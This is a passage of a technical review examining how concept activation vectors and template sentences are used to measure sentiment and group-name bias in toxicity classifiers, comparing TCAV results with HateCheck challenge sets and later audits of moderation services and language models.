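Both controls behaved as expected. Negative sentiment matters only for toxicity and insult, which is plausible because the other labels depend more on profanity, sexual content, violence or the mention of a group. The method therefore does not give high scores to everything unpleasant.

The neutral sentences have the same frame as the very negative ones but score 0 for every label, so Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the classifier is not responding to the sentence structure. With averaged CAVs, however, a score of 0 shows only that the frame does not raise the logit enough to outweigh the offset, so the frame could still have a small effect. The frame could also matter in combination with a negative word, which the neutral sentences do not test. "They are" followed by a negative word is an accusation, and the classifier may react more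 to accusations than to negative words in general.

The difference between very negative and negative sentiment could change with a different list of adjectives. Each CAV uses a random half of the 100 adjectives. If the adjectives were a random sample, averages of these halves would vary about as much as averages of whole new lists of 100, so the standard deviation in the table roughly measures how far the score might move with a different list. For toxicity, the scores of 0.87 and 0.47 differ by only about one and a half times their combined standard deviation. The scores for insult, 0.92 and 0.77, are about one standard deviation apart. The order is plausible and is the same for both labels, but another list of mildly negative adjectives could easily score 0.3 or 0.7 for toxicity.

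### Are the adjectives themselves insults?

Many very negative adjectives that describe people are insults, such as "stupid" in "They are stupid", which is an insult in most contexts. If most of the 100 adjectives were of this kind, a score of 0.92 for the label "insult" would show only that an insult classifier recognises insults. This is a risk whenever a concept nearly coincides with the label, as with the subtype labels in Civil Comments.

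Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that nobody can label the template sentences for toxicity without more context. "They are terrible" is harmless after "I don't like these computers" and toxic after "These people are immigrants". This argument is convincing for "terrible", which can describe almost anything, but less so for words that people use mainly to belittle each other. The template also doesn't specify what "they" refers to, and the researchers chose adjectives that fit people, so the classifier may treat the sentence as a remark about people by default.

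The way people rated the words suggests that the list mixes words for suffering with words of contempt. For the negative end of the scale, Mohammad asked annotators which word they associated most with "unhappiness / annoyance / negativeness / dissatisfaction / melancholy / despair". Words for suffering, such as "miserable", fit this description at least as well as contemptuous ones, but the word with the lowest valence in the lexicon is a profanity, and "toxic" is among the three lowest.

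Two results count against the simplest version of the objection. The very negative sentences score 0 for "obscene", while the profane ones score 0.75, so the adjectives do not act like swear words. The same adjectives also score 0 for every label when the sentence begins with "These things are", so the classifier's response depends on what they describe. But the second result would also be expected if the adjectives were insults, because an insult needs a person as its target. Nejadgholi and colleagues mention that they obtained similar results with the full lexicon, which makes it less likely that their selection of adjectives by hand produced the scores, though the full lexicon contains insults too.

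A minority of insults would be enough to produce a high score, because an average can be positive even when most of the values in it are not. Suppose, hypothetically, that for a given tweet 30 of the 100 adjectives have a derivative of 10 and the other 70 have a derivative of −2. The average is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so nearly every CAV would raise the logit, although 70 of the 100 adjectives lower it.

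The paper's supplementary material lists the adjectives, so a researcher could settle the question by asking a few people to sort the 100 very negative ones into words of contempt and words of misfortune, then computing a score for each group. If both groups scored high, the classifier would be responding to negative sentiment. If only the words of contempt did, "very negative sentiment" would be a misleading name for what the study measured. Computing the derivative for each sentence separately would show exactly which words are responsible. Finding these words is much easier with templates than with collected tweets, because two template sentences differ in only one word.

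### Adding the sentences to tweets

A TCAV score measures the effect of shifting a classifier's internal representations, which users don't see, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also tested changes to the text. They appended the template sentences to random tweets and measured how much the classifier's probabilities rose.

| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Profane | Random |
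|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Insult | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The probabilities rise noticeably for the same concepts that have high TCAV scores. This also holds for the profane sentences, which raise the probability of "obscene" by 0.10 and of "sexually explicit" by 0.09. The test also gives better evidence about the frame than the TCAV scores do. Adding a neutral sentence raises the probability of toxicity by only 0.01, so the frame by itself has almost no effect on the output, even if it affects the representation.

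A larger change in probability doesn't always come with a higher TCAV score. Negative adjectives raise the probability of toxicity by 0.12 and have a TCAV score of 0.47, while profane words raise the probability of "obscene" by 0.10 and have a score of 0.75. This is consistent with the TCAV score measuring how often the logit rises, not by how much.

The test also cannot show much about positive sentiment. The probability of toxicity is presumably already low for most random tweets, so it has little room to fall. If praise lowered it from 0.01 to 0.005, the average would hardly change, although the logit would fall by about 0.7. Appending the sentences to toxic comments, or measuring logits instead of probabilities, would show whether the classifier treats positive sentiment as a sign that a comment is harmless.

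Researchers used template sentences to test model outputs before anyone used them to compute CAVs. In 2018, Mohammad and Kiritchenko, who also co-wrote the template study, published the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of sentences for examining gender and race bias in about 200 sentiment analysis systems. Such tests compare a system's outputs for sentences that differ in one respect, such as the gender of the person mentioned, and do not require access to the model's layers. The appending test is a test of this kind. A developer who only wants to know whether negative adjectives make a comment more likely to be classified as toxic can use it without computing a CAV.

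### Mixing praise and contempt

Nejadgholi and colleagues believe that the TCAV score, unlike the appending test, indicates whether the classifier has learned the concept as one coherent feature. To show this, they combined the very negative and very positive sentences into a single concept, which should not be coherent, and compared it with the ordinary "negative" concept.

| | Mixed concept | Negative concept |
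|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: rise in probability | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Toxicity: TCAV score | 0.01 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.26) |
| Insult: rise in probability | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Insult: TCAV score | 0.09 (0.19) | 0.77 (0.14) |

The two concepts raise the probabilities almost equally, but only the negative one has a high TCAV score. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that TCAV, unlike the rise in probability, distinguishes coherent concepts from incoherent ones.

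There is a simpler explanation. The rise for the mixed concept is just the average of the rises for its two halves. For toxicity, this is (0.22 − 0.01)/2 = 0.105, close to the reported 0.11. The TCAV score changes more because averaging happens before the score looks at the sign. If u is the average of the very negative sentences and w the average of the very positive ones, a mixed CAV is roughly (u + w)/2, and its derivative for an input text is

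∇h(r) · (u + w)/2 = (∇h(r) · u + ∇h(r) · w)/2.

If the derivative is 1 for the very negative half and −3 for the very positive half, the mixed CAV has a derivative of −1, and the text counts as one whose logit does not rise. If this happens for almost all texts, the score falls to about 0. The very positive sentences do score 0 on their own, so their derivatives are negative or zero for every input text. The appending test does not show this cancellation, because each tweet gets only one sentence, negative or positive, and the positive ones leave the probability almost unchanged.

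The two explanations predict different scores for a mixture whose halves both raise the logit. By the formula, the mixture has a positive derivative for every text where both halves do, even if the halves are as unrelated as insults and sentences about the weather. For the label "insult", very negative adjectives scored 0.92 and profane words 0.89, so both must raise the logit for at least 0.92 + 0.89 − 1 = 81% of the tweets. A mixture of the two should therefore score about 0.81 or more. An averaged CAV can thus give a high score to an incoherent concept, and the mixture of praise and contempt scored low because its halves have opposite effects on the logit.

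This matters whenever a score is low, because a concept whose examples have strong but opposite effects can score 0, just like one that the classifier ignores. The derivatives of the individual sentences would distinguish the two cases. A direct test of coherence would be to train a linear classifier to separate the mixed sentences from neutral ones in the same frame, and check its accuracy on unseen adjectives. If sentiment lies along one direction, with neutral words in the middle, no flat boundary can separate both extremes from the neutral words, so the accuracy should be poor.

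### What the method costs

The templates need no toxicity labels, and nobody has to read or annotate whole texts, whereas methods that compare a classifier's error rates across groups need large labelled test sets. A researcher can quickly produce 100 examples of a new sentiment level with a script that fills in the template's slot.

*Interpreting Social Respect* shows how much effort it can take to collect examples. Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) applied TCAV to two versions of the toxicity model behind Perspective API, a service for detecting abusive comments. They wanted examples of positive statements about LGBTIQ+ people, which are rare in online comments, so they built a crowdsourcing platform and recruited contributors at events such as San Francisco Pride. The older version of the model had high scores for both toxic and neutral comments about these identities, while the newer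 one, whose developers had tried to reduce its bias, scored very differently for the two. This work came three years before that of Nejadgholi and colleagues, who believed they were the first to use TCAV to discover biases in text classifiers. A template can produce "Gay people are wonderful" without any of this effort, but it can't produce the variety of things that people choose to say about themselves.

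The human annotation behind a template concept was done when the lexicon was built. For valence alone, 1,020 annotators gave 243,295 pairs of answers about the most positive and most negative words. The lexicon is free for research, so later users do not have to repeat this work. They still have to select the words by hand, because a script cannot reliably identify which adjectives fit people. Nejadgholi and colleagues selected 500, which is perhaps a few hours' work. However, each choice can affect the score, and different researchers would choose differently.

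*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) extends the lexicon to about 55,000 entries, including some 10,000 phrases. Nine people rated each new entry on a scale from −3 to 3, instead of comparing words in groups of four. A word that everyone called "moderately negative" would receive about −0.67 (−2/3) and so count as "negative" under the old boundaries. To count as "very negative", it would need an average rating of −2.25 or lower. The levels may therefore not mean the same thing for old and new entries, which should be checked before combining them.

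Researchers can also use the method for properties other than sentiment, as long as someone has rated words for them. Mohammad lists lexicons for the intensity of eight emotions, including anger, fear and disgust, and one with over 44,000 words rated for anxiety. For a concept without such a list, researchers would have to collect ratings first, so the method would save much less work. The same is true for many languages other than English.

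TCAV requires access to the model's layers. Nejadgholi and colleagues could use it because the toxicity classifier is public. The computation is modest because the gradient for an input text doesn't depend on the CAV. The same 1,000 gradients per label can be used for every concept in the study, and each additional template needs only a representation of its 100 sentences. If a commercial classifier returns only a probability, a developer can still append template sentences to comments but cannot compute a TCAV score.

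## What template concepts revealed about toxicity classifiers

In their 2022 template study, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether the toxicity classifier responds to sentiment the same way regardless of which group a sentence describes. In sentences such as "They are terrible", they replaced "They" with the names of seven groups and found that some names raise the toxicity logit even in sentences of praise.

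### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Most fairness tests compare a classifier's results for different groups, such as how often it flags harmless comments about each. Procedural fairness concerns how the classifier reaches its decisions, which these tests do not show. In 2016, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues asked people what information a program may fairly use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. People generally accepted the use of the offender's own criminal history but not that of the offender's family.

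Nejadgholi and colleagues add that a fair process should give a feature similar weight for every group. They cite a lawsuit against Harvard in which the plaintiffs argued that the university gave the achievements of Asian American applicants less weight than those of white applicants. By this standard, a toxicity classifier is unfair if it ignores sentiment or relies on it too heavily in comments about some groups.

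The tested classifier was supposed to be fairer than most. Hanu had trained it to predict which groups a comment mentions as well as whether the comment is toxic, which reduced its bias on harmless comments that mention those groups.

### Nine subjects

The seven groups come from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors. The template study added two baselines, "These people" and "These things", and combined every subject with the same five lists of adjectives. The table shows the mean TCAV scores for the label "toxicity".

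| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
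| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"These people" shows the desired pattern, with high scores for negative adjectives and none for the rest. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, scores stay above 0.5 even when the adjective is very positive.

Scores for the label "identity attack" are even more uniform, at 0.97 or higher for these three groups at every level of sentiment. A comment can hardly be an identity attack without referring to a group, so a good classifier should raise this logit somewhat whenever a group's name appears, which makes these scores less worrying. That reasoning doesn't apply to "sexually explicit", for which sentences about gay people score between 0.73 and 0.88 at every level of sentiment, while all the other subjects score 0.

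The classifier shows the opposite pattern for disabled people. With negative adjectives, the toxicity score is 0.83 for "These people" but 0.01 for disabled people, and the insult score falls from 0.92 to 0.13. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the classifier is not sensitive even to very negative statements about disabled people. Their figures are less extreme than this conclusion, since very negative adjectives still score 0.41 for toxicity and 0.70 for insult.

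The published table also seems to contain an error. For disabled people, the row for "obscene" repeats the row for "toxicity", and the row for "threat" repeats the row for "insult". According to the text, only sentences about Muslims showed any sensitivity for "threat", which contradicts the 0.70 listed for disabled people. The "threat" and "obscene" rows are therefore probably the wrong ones, and the main finding still holds.

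The usual explanation, given in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), is that hate speech often mentions protected groups, so classifiers learn to treat the groups' names as signs of toxicity. This doesn't fully explain the table, because it implies that groups rarely mentioned in the training comments would have less influence. Trans people and immigrants are not among the groups that Nejadgholi and colleagues list as most often mentioned in the training data, yet neutral sentences about them score 0.78 and 0.86.

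### The group's name or the sentiment

Neutral sentences about gay people score 0.99, so the name is enough to raise the logit for nearly every input text. The sentence frame cannot be responsible, because neutral sentences with "These people" score 0. Very negative sentences about gay people score 1.00, but this does not show sensitivity to negative sentiment towards gay people, since a negative adjective has almost no room to raise the score above 0.99.

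The neutral sentences do not show whether the classifier uses sentiment differently for different groups, which is what procedural fairness is about. Because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of the derivative, a name's influence can hide the adjective's. In an example with invented numbers, the derivative is the sum of three parts: −1 from the frame and the offset in averaged CAVs, a part for the subject, and a part for the sentiment. Each cell gives the derivative followed by the score it would produce.

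| Part for the subject | Very negative (+3) | Neutral (0) | Very positive (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 7, score 1 | 4, score 1 | 1, score 1 |
| 0 | 2, score 1 | −1, score 0 | −4, score 0 |
| −3 | −1, score 0 | −4, score 0 | −7, score 0 |

The three rows resemble the results for gay people, "These people" and disabled people, but only the effect of the name differs between them. Sentiment has exactly the same effect in each row. The published scores therefore support Nejadgholi and colleagues' claim that the classifier over-relies on certain names. They are much weaker evidence that it ignores sentiment for disabled people or misuses it for gay people. A test could subtract the average neutral sentence about a group from the average very negative one, then compare the size of the resulting derivative across groups.

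The scores for "insult" suggest that sentiment does matter for the groups whose names have the strongest influence. Neutral sentences score 0.91 for gay people and 0.95 for Black people, but very positive sentences score 0 for every group. The paper concludes that a sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" makes a comment more likely to be labelled "toxic", "identity attack" and "insult". The scores support this for "toxic" and "identity attack" but contradict it for "insult".

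Even for those two, a high score does not mean that the classifier would flag the sentence. The probability could rise only from 0.001 to 0.002 and the score would still be 1. Nejadgholi and colleagues appended their "They are" sentences to tweets to measure changes in probability, but they report no similar test for the sentences about groups.

HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts in 29 tests, includes sentences for checking this in a classifier's output. Most of the texts are made from templates with a slot for the group. One test has neutral statements such as "I live with two [group]" and another has positive ones such as "I love [group]". Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on two BERT classifiers and two commercial services. The BERT classifiers got only 21% and 59% of the neutral statements right, and 22% and 53% of the positive ones. Perspective API got 84% of the neutral statements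 right but only 54% of the positive ones. The template study used a different classifier, but these results show that a group's name could cause actual errors in systems of that period, even in a friendly sentence.

### When a concept is enough for the label

In 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues turned from groups' names to negative emotion. P is globally sufficient for Q if Q occurs whenever P does. Negative emotion is not sufficient for abuse. Their example, "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed", expresses negative emotion but isn't abusive. A classifier has learned a false global sufficiency if it labels every text that contains such a concept as abusive. The researchers distinguish this error from a spurious correlation, in which the feature is irrelevant to the label, because negative emotion is a relevant sign of abuse, though not a conclusive one.

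Their first way of measuring this uses a challenge set with equal numbers of abusive and harmless texts, all of which contain the concept. A classifier that considers context should separate the two classes over a wide range of decision thresholds. One therefore plots accuracy against the threshold, takes the area under the curve, and computes

False_Suff = 1 − area.

The area has a simpler form. At a threshold t, accuracy is half the share of abusive texts with a probability of at least t, plus half the share of harmless texts below t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the first share equals the mean probability of the abusive texts, p_A, and the second equals 1 minus the mean probability of the harmless texts, p_H. This gives

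False_Suff = [1 − (p_A − p_H)] / 2.

The measure thus depends only on the gap between the two means. It is 0 for perfect separation and 0.5 when there is no gap. A classifier that gives every text a probability of 0.99 gets 0.5, but so does one that gives every text 0.01, even though the second has not learned that the concept is enough for the label. Real classifiers can behave like the second one. SiftNinja, the other commercial service that Röttger and colleagues tested, missed all 140 HateCheck texts that describe a group with very negative attributes. One therefore has to check the probabilities themselves before interpreting a value near 0.5 as false sufficiency.

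### The size of the influence

The second way needs no labelled texts. Nejadgholi and colleagues compute CAVs from template sentences and add a magnitude score to the TCAV score:

TCAV_mag = (sum of S(x) over all inputs x with S(x) > 0) / |X|.

If four input texts have the derivatives 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5, the TCAV score is 2/4 = 0.5 and the magnitude score is (0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.15. The magnitude score leaves out negative derivatives, so it would still be 0.15 if the last derivative were −50.

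*α-TCAV* (2026) offers a way to keep them by replacing the all-or-nothing count in the TCAV score with a smooth curve. The curve rises from 0 for strongly negative derivatives to 1 for strongly positive ones, and a parameter α controls how steep it is. A text whose logit hardly changes then counts as about one half.

### Three classifiers on HateCheck

The 2023 study compared three public RoBERTa classifiers, named after their training data. "Civil", the toxicity classifier from the template study, was trained on Civil Comments. "Jigsaw" was trained on the same data plus 160,000 Wikipedia comments. "TweetEval" detects offensive language and was trained on about 12,000 labelled tweets. Its encoder had first been trained on 58 million unlabelled tweets.

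The first concept was the use of negative emotion words to describe a protected group. For the challenge set, Nejadgholi and colleagues took 140 hateful texts from HateCheck's test F2, such as "[group] are disgusting", and 140 harmless ones from test F21, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Both classes contain the same kind of word, so the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

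For the template concept, the researchers filled in "[group] are [word]" with the names of all seven groups and words for disgust and anger. The words came from a lexicon that rates how strongly each word expresses an emotion, and the researchers kept only those rated at least 0.5. The paper gives the number of remaining words as 368 in one sentence and 386 in another, probably because someone swapped two digits. Each CAV came from a linear classifier trained on 50 template sentences and 200 random tweets. The table gives the results, with the values for random concepts in brackets.

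| Classifier | False_Suff | TCAV score | Magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

By the simpler formula, TweetEval's average probability of abuse was about the same for hateful descriptions as for sentences objecting to them. The gap was only 0.18 and 0.20 for the other two classifiers. The plotted probabilities show that all three flag most texts of both classes at a wide range of thresholds, so these small gaps do reflect false sufficiency. HateCheck's original results show the same weakness in Perspective API, which classified 96% of the texts in F2 correctly but only 18% of those in F21.

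Nejadgholi and colleagues observe that TweetEval stands out on both measures. But they also propose a rule for each classifier, under which a magnitude score significantly above that of random concepts suggests an influence strong enough to override context. By this rule, Civil has the problem and Jigsaw does not, although the two behave almost identically (0.41 and 0.40) on the challenge set, where the rule is supposed to predict their behavior.

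The result for Civil is also hard to reconcile with the template study. In 2022, very negative sentences about six of the seven groups scored at least 0.97 for toxicity, which the researchers took as a sign that this classifier had learned the concept. In 2023, the classifier's score of 0.67 did not differ significantly from that of random concepts, and they suggested that it might not always encode the concept coherently. The two studies used different words and different kinds of CAV, and the second combined all seven groups, including disabled people, into one concept. Computing linear CAVs from the 2022 sentences would show how much of the change comes from the method.

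### Four emotions

The second experiment used groups without special protection and separated negative emotion into disgust, anger, sadness and fear. For each emotion, Nejadgholi and colleagues wrote five abusive and five harmless sentence templates and filled them with eight groups, including doctors, teachers and Canadians, giving 40 texts per class. The template concept was "They are [word]", filled with words for that emotion.

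| Emotion | False_Suff: Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval | Magnitude: Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

TweetEval again has the highest value in every row on both measures. For all four emotions, Civil has a higher False_Suff than Jigsaw but a lower magnitude score. The two measures differ most for anger, where Civil and TweetEval score almost the same on the challenge set (0.35 and 0.36), but TweetEval's magnitude score is more than eight times Civil's.

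A possible reason is that Civil misses abuse instead of flagging harmless texts. A False_Suff of 0.35 means that the mean probabilities for abusive texts (p_A) and harmless texts (p_H) differ by 0.30, and this gap shrinks equally whether p_H rises or p_A falls. Civil's TCAV score for anger was 0.26, so it may barely respond to anger words and could give a sentence like "All doctors are abhorrent" a low probability. If so, the magnitude score would be right about Civil, and False_Suff would reflect missed abuse rather than the false alarms its name suggests. Reporting p_H separately would settle this.

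The challenge set has a weakness that F2 and F21 avoid. In the published examples, the abusive and harmless texts use different emotion words. The abusive example for anger uses "abhorrent", while the harmless one uses "infuriated" ("[group] were infuriated by the injustice"). A classifier could separate the texts by these words alone. The words also relate to the group differently, since "abhorrent" describes the disgust others feel towards the group and "infuriated" describes the group's own anger. There are also only five templates per class, so a difference as small as 0.35 against 0.36 means little.

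### Can templates replace a challenge set?

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the concept-based method gives similar results to testing on curated data and is preferable because nobody has to curate the data. The agreement on TweetEval is weaker support than it seems, because two unrelated measures would pick the same worst classifier out of three one time in three. The four emotions are not four separate confirmations, because the same three classifiers appear each time and TweetEval differs from the others in its training data, label and encoder. The only other comparison is between Civil and Jigsaw, where the two measures disagree for every emotion. A convincing test would need to correlate the two measures across perhaps 20 classifiers.

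There is also reason to expect the magnitude score and False_Suff to disagree. False sufficiency is about whether context can override the concept, but a template sentence has almost no context, and the random tweets used as inputs rarely contain objections to abuse. A classifier could respond strongly to "disgusting" in ordinary tweets and still recognise that "You have to stop calling them disgusting" is harmless. That classifier would have a high magnitude score and a low False_Suff.

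Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using their scores only to compare classifiers, because the absolute values mean little, but the magnitude score is hard to compare across classifiers. Dividing every number in a classifier's representations by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 would leave its predictions unchanged but make its derivatives along a CAV of length 1 ten times as large. The three classifiers share a basic design, which probably keeps such differences in scale small but doesn't rule them out. Dividing each derivative by the length of the gradient would remove their effect on the score.

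Template concepts also save only a modest amount of labour, since the emotion challenge set required ten sentence templates per emotion, which one person could write in an afternoon. The challenge set also works on any classifier that returns probabilities. Template concepts are more useful as a quick first check, to find concepts worth testing with a challenge set. Even then, according to both studies, a clean result doesn't show that a model is fair or free of flaws, because the test covers only the concepts and groups that someone thought to include.

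### Newer moderation systems

Later audits have examined newer systems, though mostly through their outputs. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 with over five million queries. It measured errors by group, swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, and computed SHAP values for individual words. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and most missed a lot of hate against disabled people. This pattern is close to the one in the template study, except that Google's service also flagged most harmless texts about disabled people on one dataset.

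*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) audited four services and found the largest disparities for sexual orientation. It compared how often each service flags comments about different groups, whether or not the comments are toxic. By this measure Google's service looked fairest, with results close to those of a baseline that assigns labels at random. But Hartmann and colleagues found that the same service flagged 58% of harmless texts from Civil Comments, so it may look fair only because it flags many comments about every group.

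A classifier built on concepts can still have this problem. *Gated Concept Adapters* notes that mentions of identity can enter the concepts such a model learns. The paper reduces the influence of these mentions after training by adjusting how much each concept counts, without retraining the encoder.

The most recent results differ from those of 2022. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used HateCheck to test four large language models from Chinese providers, prompted to detect hate speech. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%. They wrongly flagged harmless texts about some groups more often than others, but these differences largely disappeared on the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups. One model, for example, wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless texts about Black people, but 8 of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck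 includes for only some of the groups.

The models were also far more accurate than the older classifiers on denouncements of hate. One model, which Wang and Song single out for this kind of error, correctly classified 84% of the texts that quote hate to condemn it. In 2020, Perspective API got 16% right, and the two BERT classifiers 27% and 33%. Some of the improvement could come from HateCheck being in the models' training data, since it has been public for years. The error rates also count only final labels, so they would miss cases where a name slightly raises the chance of a hateful label without changing the final one.

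The remaining differences mostly concerned women. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The template study had not found this, as its scores for very negative sentences about women were close to 1. None of the four models missed hate against disabled people significantly more often than hate against the other groups, although the older classifier had seemed to underrate it.

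Wang and Song also asked the models to explain each decision. One model called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike of an individual, but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate against a group. It made this distinction in 22 of the 30 templates where it had missed hate against women. Such explanations may not describe how a model reached its decision. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not significantly reduce the gap for women, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition does not mention immigrants, and the same model missed more of the hate against them when the prompt included it.

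## What minimal templates leave out

Every template result so far comes from sentences made up of a subject, "are" and a single adjective. These sentences are easy to control because they contain so little, but that also limits the ideas they can express and may make them unlike the comments a classifier normally processes.

### Ideas that no single word carries

A template can only represent a concept that a word or short phrase expresses by itself. "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult because it implies that women are usually not smart, and no single word in the template's slot could express that. If the sentence ended in "for a beginner", it would be encouragement. Templates can't represent irony either. "Great work, as always" can be a bitter complaint, but "They are ironic" is a literal statement about people who use irony.

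Nejadgholi and colleagues end their 2022 template study by naming profanity, threats of violence, and dehumanising and othering language as concepts to examine next. Profanity fits the template's slot, and they had already used it as a control. Dehumanising language fits if the slot takes nouns, as in "They are vermin". But a threat can contain no violent word, as in "I know where you live", and othering, which presents a group as outsiders, often takes a whole sentence to express, such as "They have never really belonged here".

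A researcher could let the slot hold longer phrases, such as "good with money" for a stereotype. But someone would then have to write each phrase and judge whether it expresses the stereotype, which is the work templates were meant to avoid. A high score for negative adjectives is therefore no reason to expect a classifier to recognise condescension, jokes or the kind of implicit abuse that annotators found in tweets about the pandemic.

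### Suffering and judgement in one list

In 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues gave "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" as a harmless example. The sentence ends in a filled template, "they are oppressed". "They are oppressed" and "They are disgusting" can both be examples of a negative concept, although the first describes what people suffer and the second condemns them.

Sorting the words by emotion does not solve this. In the 2023 challenge set, "scary" and "threatened" come from the same list of fear words, and "pathetic" and "crushed" come from the same list of sadness words. "They are scary" expresses the speaker's fear of the group, while "They are threatened" attributes fear to the group.

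Nejadgholi and colleagues report that disgust and anger influence all three classifiers more than sadness and fear do. Their magnitude scores support this for disgust, but anger scores the same as sadness for the Civil classifier (0.02) and the same as fear for Jigsaw (0.05). If a classifier mainly responds to judgements, "scary" should raise the logit more than "infuriated", even though anger is reported to have more influence than fear. Scoring the words individually would test this.

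Adding "and I feel sorry for them" to each sentence is a rough way to sort the words. The phrase sounds natural after "They are oppressed" and odd after "They are disgusting". After "They are pathetic" it could express sympathy or contempt, so a person would still have to classify some words or leave them out.

### One grammatical construction

Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 study that they tested only one grammatical construction. Their scores therefore do not show how the classifier treats "terrible" in these sentences:

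- "They are not terrible." (negation)
- "My neighbour says they are terrible." (reported speech)
- "I feel terrible about what happened to them." (the writer's own emotion)

A good classifier should respond less to all three than to "They are terrible", so a concept score from the original frame would overstate how harmful negative words are in general. The classifiers had already made errors of this kind on HateCheck's sentences that object to hate, but the templates contain no such sentences.

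The most important omission is the writer's own emotion, because the 2023 paper warns that classifiers may wrongly flag members of marginalised groups who describe discrimination. People usually describe such experiences in the first person, as in "I felt humiliated". The paper leaves the writer's emotion for future work.

### Short sentences and real comments

TCAV computes a direction from the template sentences, then measures the effect of that direction on real tweets. If three-word sentences lie in a region of representation space that contains no ordinary comments, the direction from neutral to negative may be different for templates than for comments.

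The closest available measurement concerns words for demographic groups rather than sentiment. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes on language models' representations to distinguish, for example, sentences about men from sentences about women. They then had a language model rewrite the template sentences more naturally, keeping the words that mark the group. In the three models they tested this way, the probes still separated the groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. But the distance between the groups, relative to the spread within each group, fell to between 24% and 57% of its value for templates. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. Templates therefore make groups look more distinct than they are in more varied text. TCAV depends on a direction learned from templates also working on other text, but Hai and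 Li did not test whether it works on the rewritten sentences.

The difference between templates and real text was a particular risk in the 2023 study, which trained linear classifiers to separate template sentences from random tweets. The classifiers could do this using length, punctuation and grammar alone, so the same templates filled with neutral words would have been a better contrast.

The 2022 appending test gives some evidence that the classifier also reacts to very negative adjectives outside the template region, because the test used longer, more ordinary texts. It does not show that the CAV points in the right direction for real comments. To check that, one could train a linear classifier on negative and neutral templates and test whether it detects negative sentiment in a few hundred labelled comments.

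### When the wording changes but the meaning does not

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) studied how much the exact wording of templates matters when measuring social bias. They took templates from earlier bias tests for four tasks and reworded them by hand, changing the tense, swapping active and passive voice, or using synonyms. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the reworded templates. All the models tested were versions of RoBERTa-base, and most of the classifiers discussed here are built on models of that size.

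For sentiment analysis, one study made 40 variants of seven templates, such as "[person] feels [emotion]", and tested whether the model rated sentences about men and women differently. Thirteen variants led to a different conclusion from the original template. Only one reversed the direction of the bias. The other 12 changed whether the difference was significant, which can happen after a small change if the original result was close to the threshold. Some variants also change the meaning. For example, "[person] is dealing with a [word] situation" describes the person's circumstances instead of their feelings.

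The toxicity test is closer to the template studies, because it used a RoBERTa classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and sentences that combine adjectives with the names of groups. For each group, Seshadri and colleagues compared the rate at which the classifier wrongly flagged harmless sentences with its overall rate of such errors, then added up the differences. Rewording lowered this sum from 7.69 to 5.78, but the same sum for missed toxic sentences rose from 1.22 to 2.77.

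The choice of construction mattered more than the rewording. For "You are a [adjective] [identity]", the sum for wrongly flagged sentences was 19.2, and the rewordings averaged 14.9. For "Being [identity] is [adjective]", the sum was 3.71, and the rewordings averaged 1.66. A researcher who used only the first construction would have reported a bias about five times as large as one who used only the second.

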